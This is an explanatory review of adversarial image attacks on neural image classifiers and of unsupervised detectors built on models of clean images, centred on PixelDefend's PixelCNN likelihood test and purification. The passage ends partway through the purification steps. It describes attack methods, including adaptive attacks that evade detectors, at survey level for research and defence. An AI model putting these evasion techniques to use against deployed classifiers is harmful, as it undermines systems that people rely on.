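# Detecting adversarial images with models of what clean images look like

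## What is an adversarial image, and what must a detector do?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints it. The network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph as a panda. The researchers then added a faint pattern that changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

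NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes the use of adversarial images as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained classifier but not the classifier itself. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem, called poisoning.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a reason why such a small change is enough. A neural network repeatedly multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose a picture has n pixel values and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixel values, even though each value still changes by only ε. Random noise of the same strength has little effect because its ups and downs mostly cancel, so the harm depends much more on the direction of the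 change than on its size.

### Measuring the change

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial image. Let x be a clean image, meaning one from the ordinary data source that no attacker has altered, and suppose the classifier labels it correctly. An image x′ is adversarial if the classifier gives it a different label from x, its distance from x is at most ε, and every pixel value is within the permitted range. The number ε is the perturbation budget.

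The definition leaves the choice of distance open. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use, all of them norms, that is, ways of reducing a list of changes to one number:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add up the squares and take the root.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, so a budget in this norm lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by up to ε.

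Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8 steps is then 8/255, or about 3% of the range, and a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has three values per pixel, or 3,072 in all. Moving every value by 8 steps gives an L∞ distance of 0.031, an L2 distance of about 1.74 and an L0 distance of 1,024 pixels. Switching one pixel of a greyscale picture from black to white gives a distance of 1 in all three norms. This second change is smaller than the first by L0 and L2 but far larger by L∞, so readers need to know the norm to interpret a budget.

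None of the norms matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede. In most of the experiments in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed pixel values by at most 16 steps, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. Carlini and Wagner made a large network mislabel photographs with much smaller changes, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

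The experiments often use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, including trucks, cats and ships. ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly test on its 50,000 validation images. Results on MNIST tend to make a defence look better than it is, because nearly all the pixels are pure black or pure white, which makes perturbations easier to detect.

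### The attacks that recur

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's error, which measures how fast the error changes as each pixel value increases.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient), so that every value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the error.
- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats that step many times at a small size and clips the picture back to within ε after each one.
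- Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, apply it, is the same procedure restarted from random points inside the budget.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the boundary between labels as flat, steps to the nearest part of it and repeats until the label changes, which approximates the smallest L2 change that will do.
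- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for an image that minimises the distance from the original plus a penalty for not yet having the wrong label; a setting called confidence pushes the image further into the wrong class.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks in turn, two of them improved forms of PGD, with no settings to tune.

Multi-step attacks leave far fewer images correctly classified than single-step attacks. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 89.1% of clean test images correctly. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the single-step attack FGSM cut that to 14.5%, while the multi-step attacks BIM and PGD cut it to 1.9% and 0.8%. Weak attacks also make defences look better than they are. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defended classifiers, accuracy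 was lower than published for all but two, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

One defense is to make the classifier itself more robust, chiefly by adversarial training, which adds adversarial images with their correct labels to the training data. This helps, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 such CIFAR-10 classifiers under an L∞ budget of 8 steps. The most robust kept 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and scored 93.6% on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Detection sounds easier, because a detector only has to recognize that something is wrong with an image and reject it, without recovering the right label.

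### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A detector typically computes one number per image, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), for example, a higher score means that the image is more likely to be adversarial, and the detector flags images that score above the threshold. Two rates measure how well a detector works. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial images that it flags. (Aldahdooh and colleagues count only those that change the classifier's label, since a failed attack does no harm.) The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags.

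Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much alone. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, called AUROC or AUC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance. An area below 0.5 means that clean images tend to score higher than adversarial ones.

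The area under the ROC curve can mislead because it includes thresholds that nobody would use. A detector that catches no adversarial images at false positive rates below 5%, and all of them at 5% and above, has an area of 0.95. Yet it is useless if no more than 1% of clean images can be rejected. When few incoming images are adversarial, even a low false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false.

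### Learning from attacks, or from clean images alone

The obvious way to build a detector is to train a second classifier to tell adversarial images from clean ones. Grosse et al. and Gong et al. each proposed a version of this, and Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt both in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. The detectors caught nearly all FGSM images. When trained on MNIST images from the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, they caught about 98% of new images from that attack. On CIFAR-10, the same approach had to wrongly flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of adversarial ones.

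A more basic difficulty is that a detector of this kind learns what its training attacks look like, and an attacker can use a different one. *KoALA* (2025) and *NeuroTrace* (2026), which propose newer detectors, describe this as the usual weakness of trained detectors, which can do badly on attacks that were not in the training set.

This is why the second kind of detector, which researchers call unsupervised, is appealing. The designer fits a model to clean images only, without using any attacks, and the detector measures how typical each new image is and flags the atypical ones. Even the threshold can come from clean data. If the designer scores a few thousand clean images that were not used to fit the model and sets the threshold to flag the most atypical 5%, the false positive rate will be close to 5% as long as the incoming clean images resemble those. Examples include PixelDefend, which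 scores an image by its probability under a model of clean images, and feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's output before and after simplifying the image.

Such a detector was supposed to catch attacks that nobody had yet invented, because it looks for any departure from clean images rather than for the marks of one method. Goodfellow and colleagues had already given a reason to try this in 2014, when they wrote that classifiers do well on naturally occurring data and fail at points that "do not have high probability in the data distribution". But the detector will catch new attacks only if adversarial images are atypical by the measure it uses, and if an attacker cannot find ones that are typical. The definition of an adversarial image guarantees neither condition, since it requires only a small change and a wrong label.

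### Density and likelihood

Many of these detectors measure typicality by probability density. The chance that an adult is exactly 170 cm tall, for example, is zero, but some share of adults fall in a narrow band around 170 cm. The density at 170 cm is the value that this share, divided by the band's width, approaches as the band shrinks. Density is higher around more common heights. Similarly, a CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value, and the density at that point describes how concentrated images are around it.

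Nobody knows the true density of natural images, so a density model estimates it from clean images. The likelihood of an image is the value that the trained model assigns to it. Two models trained on the same images can assign quite different likelihoods to the same image, so a low likelihood depends on the model as well as the image. Likelihood also differs from a classifier's confidence. A density model estimates how probable the image itself is, whatever its label, while a classifier estimates the probability of a label given the image. A classifier may assign 99% probability to "panda" for an image unlike anything in its training data.

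Since pixel values are whole numbers, some models give each possible picture a probability instead of a density. There are 256 to the power 3,072 possible pictures of CIFAR-10 size, so nearly all these probabilities are extremely small, and researchers report them on a logarithmic scale. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values in the picture, so lower means more probable. A model that rated all pictures equally would give each one 8 bits per dimension. A picture at 3 bits per dimension has probability 2 to the power −9,216. If two pictures differ by only 0.1 bits per dimension, the model rates the lower-scoring one about 2 to the power 307 times as probable as the other.

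### What the attacker knows

A static attack tries to fool only the classifier, while an adaptive attack tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has all of this, including the detector's internal parameters.

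These levels are easy to confuse with the terms white-box, gray-box and black-box. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its defences, black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge beyond perhaps the ability to submit queries, and gray-box for anything in between. In many papers on detection, however, "white-box" refers only to knowledge of the classifier, and the attack is still static. For example, in the comparison of eight detectors by Aldahdooh and colleagues, some attacks use the classifier's gradients, but none uses any knowledge of the detector. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, try to avoid this confusion by listing separately what an attacker knows about the model, the data, the training and the defence.

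An adaptive attack usually runs the same search as a static one but minimises a different quantity. To attack the detector of Gong and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and detector into one function with an extra label, "adversarial", which the function outputs whenever the detector would flag the image. They then ran their ordinary attack on the combined function, targeting a wrong label other than "adversarial". On MNIST the attack succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10 the average change increased by less than 5%. An attacker with limited knowledge can train a substitute detector on similar data and attack that instead. The resulting images often pass the real detector too, a property called transferability.

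A detector that fails against a static attack will also fail against the others, so the static test is a minimum requirement. Passing it shows much less than failing it, because the attacker in that test was not trying to avoid detection. *GraphRectify* (2026) repeats the warning that detectors that look reliable against non-adaptive attacks often fail against adaptive ones, so its final evaluation uses attacks that target the classifier and detector together.

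## Do adversarial images lie where clean images are rare?

The assumption behind these detectors, that adversarial images are unusual, comes in at least four forms, which researchers often run together:

- Adversarial images have low density, meaning that clean images are sparse in the space around them.
- They lie off the data manifold. Most settings of the pixels look like static, so natural images presumably occupy only a thin, lower-dimensional region of pixel space, and this region is the manifold.
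- They are atypical: some measurable property of the image has a value that few clean images share.
- They lie close to a decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another.

A two-dimensional example shows that being adversarial and lying where clean data are rare are different properties. Suppose that all clean data lie on a horizontal line in the plane, from x = −1 to x = 1. They are spread evenly along it, except that one point in a hundred falls in a strip only 0.001 long around x = 0.5, and almost none fall beyond x = 0.9. The correct label is "left" for negative x and "right" for positive x, but the trained classifier puts the boundary at x = 0.02 instead of x = 0.

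| Point | Low density? | Off the line? | Atypical? | Near the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | no | no | no | yes |
| (0.95, 0) | yes | no | yes | no |
| (0.7, 0.3) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (0.5, 0) | no | no | yes | no |

Only (0.01, 0) is adversarial. An attacker can reach it by moving the clean point (0.03, 0) a distance of 0.02, and the classifier labels it "left" although it belongs on the right. It is on the line and its density is ordinary, so a detector based on a perfect model of the clean data would not flag it. The point (0.5, 0) lies in a strip that contains only one clean point in a hundred, but the strip is so short that the density there is about 20 times the usual value.

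The claim that adversarial images lie close to a decision boundary is the weakest of the four. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) relies on this closeness to detect them, and the claim fits attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. But an attacker can push the image further past the boundary, for example by raising the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### The argument from scarce training data

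Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, give the low-density claim its clearest justification. They attribute adversarial errors to covariate shift, which means that the inputs a classifier meets in use come from a different distribution than its training inputs. Their comparison is with a classifier that learns from MNIST digits and then has to read photographs of house numbers. The argument has three premises:

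1. Classifiers are unreliable on inputs of a kind that was scarce in training.
2. Adversarial images lie in regions where training images are scarce.
3. A density model trained on the same images can measure this scarcity.

If all three premises hold, a low likelihood should identify an adversarial image. Song and colleagues support the second premise by noting that adversarial images made for one classifier often fool others. Low density would explain this, since classifiers trained on the same images have few or no training examples in the same regions. They also report that a density model gave adversarial images lower likelihoods than clean ones.

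However, classifiers do not always mislabel rare images. When Song and colleagues added random noise of up to 8 steps to CIFAR-10 images, nearly all of them became improbable under the density model, but the classifier still labelled 87.3% correctly, compared with 92.0% without the noise. They argue that this tolerance comes from the classifier's design and that a classifier could fit the training data without it. As an example, they define a second classifier that guesses at random whenever an image's likelihood is too low. They estimate that it would score 90.6% on clean images and only 11.0% on noisy ones.

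That answers the objection, but a larger gap is that the argument also depends on classifiers being reliable where training images are plentiful, which is not one of its three premises. If classifiers are unreliable there, an attacker can look for errors there instead.

### Directions that clean images rarely use

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) provided some of the earliest evidence that adversarial images are unusual. It used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in pixel space along which a set of images varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Any image can then be written as a list of coefficients, one per direction. Clean images vary very little along the last directions.

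Hendrycks and Gimpel divided each coefficient by its usual spread in the training data and used the variance of the late coefficients as the detection score. The late coefficients started at about the 2,500th of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and about the 700th of 784 for MNIST. The area under the ROC curve was 1.00 for FGSM on both datasets. For an iterative attack, it was 1.00 on MNIST and 0.928 on CIFAR-10. They also tried an adaptive attack that had to keep the variance within one standard deviation of the average for clean images. It produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

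In these results, every FGSM image on MNIST had a variance more than ten billion standard deviations from the clean mean, which is suspiciously large. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame. The last principal components consist mostly of these pixels, and the last 74 together contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Dividing by such a small spread turns any faint mark on the border into an enormous coefficient. The detector was therefore responding to a quirk of how MNIST was constructed, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged.

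On CIFAR-10, where image borders are not blank, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean images and images from their own attack. This conflicts with the earlier figure of 0.928, probably because the attacks differ. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so it leaves less of a trace than the methods Hendrycks and Gimpel used.

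Carlini and Wagner also tested whether attacks need the rare directions. Bhagoji et al. had proposed an MNIST classifier that uses only the leading principal components. Fooling the most robust version, which used 25 components, took nearly three times as large a change as fooling one that used all 784. But both were simple networks, and the 25-component version was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard type for images. When Carlini and Wagner gave a convolutional network images rebuilt from the leading components alone, it was no more robust than before. Attacks that changed only those components worked, and the detector missed them because they left the late coefficients unchanged.

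Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2019) later revived the idea in another form in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, computing components separately for each ImageNet picture from its rows. They rebuilt each picture from more and more components and recorded how many it took for the network to settle on its final label, and with what probability. A detector using these two numbers averaged 93.36% accuracy on attacks and networks other than the one it was trained on. However, its training included adversarial images, and all the attacks were static.

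### Errors in the middle of the data

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tests whether adversarial inputs have to leave the data distribution. The true distribution of photographs is unknown, so the paper uses an invented dataset whose distribution is known exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. The points are uniformly distributed on each sphere, so moving along a sphere does not change the density.

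They trained a neural network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million more, and found no errors. They then ran PGD, rescaling the point after every step so that it stayed on its own sphere, and this attack did find errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Errors were too rare to appear among the 20 million test points, yet almost every point had one nearby. The same attack found no errors when the data had fewer than 100 dimensions.

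Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a small error rate on this dataset must behave this way. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. This distance is largest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to the equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. For 500 dimensions and 99% accuracy, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles it, to about 0.21.

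They concluded that there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic" by which to detect adversarial inputs in this setting, because those inputs are ordinary errors that happen to be close to correctly classified points.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to real images, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge. The spheres extend equally in all directions, while MNIST images vary mostly along a few. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of MNIST images. The average distance from an image to this set was 6.59, compared with only 1.3 to the errors of an actual network with a 0.7% error rate. Geometry alone therefore does not force errors on MNIST to be so close. The errors are avoidable even for the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect classifier for them that withstands attack and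 is based on the distances between a new point and the training points. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) suggests that the network overfits in places and that its outputs do not reflect its uncertainty there. If so, measuring that uncertainty might reveal the errors even though density cannot.

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) question whether the true density of adversarial images determines if a model can detect them. An attack that leaves the true density unchanged may still change the density that a model assigns. They consider a classifier that models the density of each class separately and picks the class under which the image is most probable. To fool it, an attacker has to find an image whose class likelihoods the model gets wrong. If the model underrates the correct class without overrating another,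 the total likelihood falls and the detector flags the image. The attack goes undetected only if the model gives the image a high enough likelihood under a wrong class.

Fetaya and colleagues go on to show that a nearly perfect model can make this mistake. In their example, with numbers filled in, nearly all of class A lies in a 500-dimensional shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1, and one A point in a thousand lies in the ball inside it. One B point in a million also lies in that ball, and the rest of B is far away. The model has class B exactly right but spreads class A evenly over everything within radius 1.1. This is close to the truth, because the inner ball has only about 2 parts in 10²¹ of that volume. But the model therefore assigns almost no probability to A points in the ball, and labels everything there B. An attacker can move almost any A point inwards by at most 0.1 and get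 the wrong label, while the likelihood goes up. As in the short strip of the two-dimensional example, few clean points fall in the inner ball, but the density there is high.

### Leaving the manifold or staying on it

The best direct evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They also built a dataset with a known manifold, this time of images showing the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. They attacked a classifier with PGD, then searched the images that the letter-making process could produce for the one nearest each adversarial image. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold. Handwritten characters gave the same result, although there they had to approximate the manifold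 from each image's 50 nearest neighbours. Their attack budget was large, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the 8/255 common for CIFAR-10.

Stutz and colleagues then attacked without leaving the manifold. They changed the settings that generate the image, such as the rotation of a letter, instead of its pixels. For real images, they used a neural network trained to generate pictures of each class. These attacks also succeeded but were significantly harder to carry out. The changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8, and were usually larger in pixel terms than those of an ordinary attack. The attacks became less successful as the classifier's accuracy on new clean images improved, so the researchers regard such images as ordinary classification errors. A detector that measures distance from the manifold could therefore catch the PGD images and still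 miss these. The main drawback for the attacker is that the change is more visible, which doesn't matter to every attacker. *SCOOTER* (2025), which is about attacks with no fixed pixel budget, describes a 2023 attack that searches along a manifold inside a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

Recent work on defences still tends to assume that attacks leave the manifold. *NAPPure* (2025) describes this as the typical assumption behind purification, which moves an image towards more probable images before classifying it. *GeoDetect* (2026) supports the assumption with new evidence from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In CLIP's feature space, adversarial images have more of their energy in directions that clean images rarely use. Hendrycks and Gimpel looked for much the same signal in pixels. *GeoDetect*'s proof assumes that clean images lie near a manifold in the feature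 space and covers one mathematically optimal form of attack, so it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately stays near the manifold.

### Brittle features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain adversarial images without relying on scarce data. They call any number computed from an image a feature, and a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation holds under the worst change the attacker's budget allows, and non-robust otherwise. Non-robust features help classify clean images, so classifiers learn them in ordinary training, but an attacker can reverse the correlation with a change too faint for people to see.

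Their main experiment began with the CIFAR-10 training images. They chose a new class for each image at random, altered the image slightly until a classifier gave it that class, and then changed its label to match. To a person, the new labels look wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently misleading. The new classifier still scored 43.7%. The faint patterns the attack added must therefore also occur in clean images and indicate the class there.

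*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that initially sceptical research groups replicated and extended these findings. The account is incomplete, though, because Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that contain no such useful patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Newer explanations focus on the network itself. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) relates a network's robustness to the number of dimensions of the set of all inputs that it assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence.

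If Ilyas and colleagues are right, covariate shift is at best part of the explanation, because the classifier errs by relying on patterns it learned correctly from plentiful data. Adversarial images could still have low density. The faint pattern that goes with cats and the shape of a dog are both common among clean images, but the combination may be rare. To detect it, a density model would have to learn which faint patterns normally accompany which shapes, and give a mismatch enough weight to stand out from the other ways clean images differ from one another.

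## How does PixelDefend test and repair an image?

Song and colleagues built the PixelDefend defence on the low-density argument. It uses one density model both to detect adversarial images and to repair them. It ranks a new image's likelihood against those of the training images and flags the image if it ranks too low. To repair an image, it makes small changes that raise the image's likelihood, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The classifier doesn't need to change, so an operator could add PixelDefend to a system that is already running.

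### Predicting an image one value at a time

The density model is PixelCNN, a neural network from *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016). It relies on the chain rule of probability: the probability of a whole sequence is the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A CIFAR-10 image is a sequence of 3,072 colour values, x₁ to x₃₀₇₂, so

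p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x₃₀₇₂ | x₁, …, x₃₀₇₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". This equation holds exactly for any distribution of images. The approximation comes from the network, which has to estimate each factor.

The sequence runs through the image row by row from the top, and from left to right within each row. Within a pixel, the network predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) kept this order in a later version of the network. To predict a pixel's green value, for example, the network can use only pixels in the rows above, pixels to its left in the same row, and the pixel's own red value.

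For each colour value, the network outputs 256 probabilities, one for every number from 0 to 255. In a patch of clear sky, most of the probability should fall on numbers close to those of the neighbouring pixels, while at the edge of an object it should spread out more. Van den Oord and colleagues designed the network to treat the 256 numbers as separate categories, so it has to learn from the training images that 51 and 52, for example, are similar shades.

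An ordinary convolutional network combines each pixel with its neighbours on all sides, so it could copy the value it is supposed to predict. Van den Oord and colleagues prevent this with masks, which set to zero every weight that would carry information from the current value or a later one. When the whole image is known, the masked network can compute all 3,072 predictions in a single pass, so PixelDefend can score an image quickly. Repairing an image is much slower because, as when generating a new one, the network needs each value as input before it can predict the next.

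Taking logarithms turns the long product into a sum. The bits per dimension of an image are the average, over its 3,072 colour values, of −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to the value that occurred. A value predicted with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit to the total, one predicted with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits, and one predicted with probability 1/1,000 adds about 10. The average is also roughly the number of bits per colour value that a compression program based on the model would need to store the image.

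On CIFAR-10 test images, a multivariate Gaussian scored 4.70 bits per dimension and the original PixelCNN scored 3.14. Song and colleagues used a modified version of a successor, PixelCNN++, which averaged 3.0 on their test images.

### From a likelihood to a p-value

A likelihood of 2 to the power −9,216 means little by itself, so Song and colleagues compare it with the likelihoods of the training images. Let N be the number of training images, and let T be the number of them that PixelCNN rates no more probable than the new image. The detection score is

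p = (T + 1)/(N + 1)

and a small value counts against the image. This is a p-value in the usual statistical sense. It gives the chance of a rank at least this low if the new image comes from the same distribution as the training images.

The formula follows from symmetry. Imagine sorting the new image and the N training images from least to most probable, with no ties. If the new image comes from the same source as the training images, it is equally likely to occupy any of the N + 1 positions. It has at most t training images below it when it is in one of the lowest t + 1 positions, which has probability (t + 1)/(N + 1). Setting t to the observed count T gives the p-value. Ties can only raise T, which makes the test less likely to flag an image.

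CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 249 of them are no more probable than the new image, then p = 250/50,001, or about 0.005. An operator who flags every image with p at or below 0.005 should expect about one false alarm for every 200 clean images. The smallest possible p-value, for an image less probable than every training image, is 1/50,001, or 0.00002.

Using a p-value lets the operator choose the false positive rate in advance, but it separates adversarial images from clean ones no better than the likelihood alone. Flagging images with p at or below 0.005 is the same as flagging those whose likelihood falls below a fixed cut-off, so the ROC curve is the same with or without the ranking. A p-value of 0.005 also does not mean that the image has a 99.5% chance of being adversarial, because that chance also depends on how common adversarial images are and how low they usually rank.

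That advantage depends on exchangeability, which means that clean inputs and reference images are so alike in origin that every ordering of them is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if the clean inputs come from a new camera or use different compression. Such images may rank low even though nobody has attacked them.

It also fails, more subtly, when the reference images are the ones used to train the density model. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula for outlier detection in general, but it splits the clean data, trains the model on one part and ranks new inputs against the other. PixelDefend ranks inputs against PixelCNN's own training images, which the model was trained to rate as probable. For the original PixelCNN, training images averaged 3.08 bits per dimension and test images 3.14. Clean test images should therefore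 rank a little too low, and the detector should flag slightly more of them than the p-value threshold implies. The effect is probably small, since the gap is only 0.06 bits and some clean images score more than 1.5 bits above the average.

Holding out reference images solves that problem, but the guarantee still holds only on average over possible sets of reference images, as Bates and colleagues stress. With 1,000 held-out images and a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the true rate for one set would typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%. With 50,000 images, it would typically be within about 0.04 points.

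Exchangeability controls only the false positive rate, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any adversarial images. For detection, PixelDefend separately assumes that an attack lowers the likelihood PixelCNN assigns to the image. Song and colleagues state the test's alternative hypothesis as any difference between the image's distribution and that of clean images, but the p-value is small only when the likelihood is low. Images from a different distribution would therefore pass if their likelihoods were as high as those of clean images.

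### What the test catches

Song and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common type of deep convolutional network. The ResNet labelled 92% of clean test images correctly. They altered test images in five ways, never changing a colour value by more than 8 steps. PixelCNN used no information about the attacks or the ResNet.

| Change to the image | ResNet accuracy | Shift of the p-values towards zero |
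|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | almost none |
| Random noise | 87% | strong |
| FGSM | 15% | strong |
| BIM | 0% | strong |
| DeepFool | 6% | weaker |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | weaker |

If exchangeability held perfectly, the p-values of clean test images would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They nearly were, which suggests that ranking against training images did little harm here. The p-values of images altered by noise, FGSM or BIM bunched near zero. Those of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images also shifted clearly toward zero, but less, probably because these attacks leave much of the 8-step budget unused.

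In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) repeated the detection experiment with another PixelCNN, which averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test set. They set the threshold at 4.68 bits, which flagged 1% of clean images and 99.7% of images from a static PGD attack with a budget of 8 steps.

As the table shows, though, the test can flag images that do not fool the classifier. In Song and colleagues' data, a threshold of 4.5 bits per dimension would reject 175 of 10,000 clean images but 9,874 of 10,000 noisy ones, most of which the ResNet labels correctly. This could be a nuisance in practice, for instance with a camera that takes grainy pictures in poor light.

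A better density model would not solve this problem. The noise moves each colour value by a whole number of steps between −8 and 8, with all 17 possibilities equally likely. Nothing in the image helps predict which one occurs, so any model needs at least log₂ 17, or about 4.1, bits per colour value on average for noisy images. Clipping at 0 and 255 would lower this slightly, but it is well above the clean average of 3.0. For noise of up to 2 steps, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 2.3 bits, so it no longer implies that noisy images must score worse than clean ones.

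The calculation suggests that PixelCNN picks out FGSM and BIM images for much the same reason, because they contain a fine pattern that the neighbouring pixels do not predict. The likelihood doesn't depend on how the pattern affects the classifier.

Song and colleagues also point out that PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction", because it is relatively easy to detect changes that lower an image's probability but not changes that raise it. The rank test shares this limitation. If PixelCNN assigns an image a higher probability than every training image, then T = N and p = 1, the best possible result. Density models sometimes give such high likelihoods even to pictures from an unrelated dataset. An attacker's image can therefore pass the test without looking typical in every respect, as long as its likelihood is high enough.

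### Moving an image back towards the clean data

A detector can only reject an image, and Song and colleagues wanted a system that would still label it correctly. Their solution was purification: if low density causes the errors, making the image more probable should bring it back to where the classifier is reliable. Stated exactly, the problem is to find the image X* that

maximises p(X*), subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

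where X is the incoming image and ε_defend, the defence radius, is the most that purification may change any colour value. The limit is there to keep the picture's meaning the same.

If the defence radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the original clean image is among the candidates. But purification searches for the most probable candidate, which may not be the original. The hope is only that the classifier will label the result correctly.

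Checking all the candidates is impossible. With a radius of 16 steps, each colour value has up to 33 options, which makes about 10 to the power 4,665 possible images. The usual alternative is to follow the gradient of the likelihood. Song and colleagues tried this with L-BFGS-B, a standard method for optimising many variables when each has an upper and a lower limit. They started the search from 100 random points around each of ten test images altered by FGSM. Most attempts made the image less probable, which they attributed to PixelCNN's rugged gradient landscape.

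They therefore used a greedy procedure, which makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead:

1. Copy the incoming image, and go through the copy's colour values in PixelCNN's order.
2. For each value x, work out the permitted range, from x − ε_defend to x + ε_defend, cut off at 0 and 255.
3. Run PixelCNN on the copy, including the changes made so far, to get the 256 probabilities for this value.
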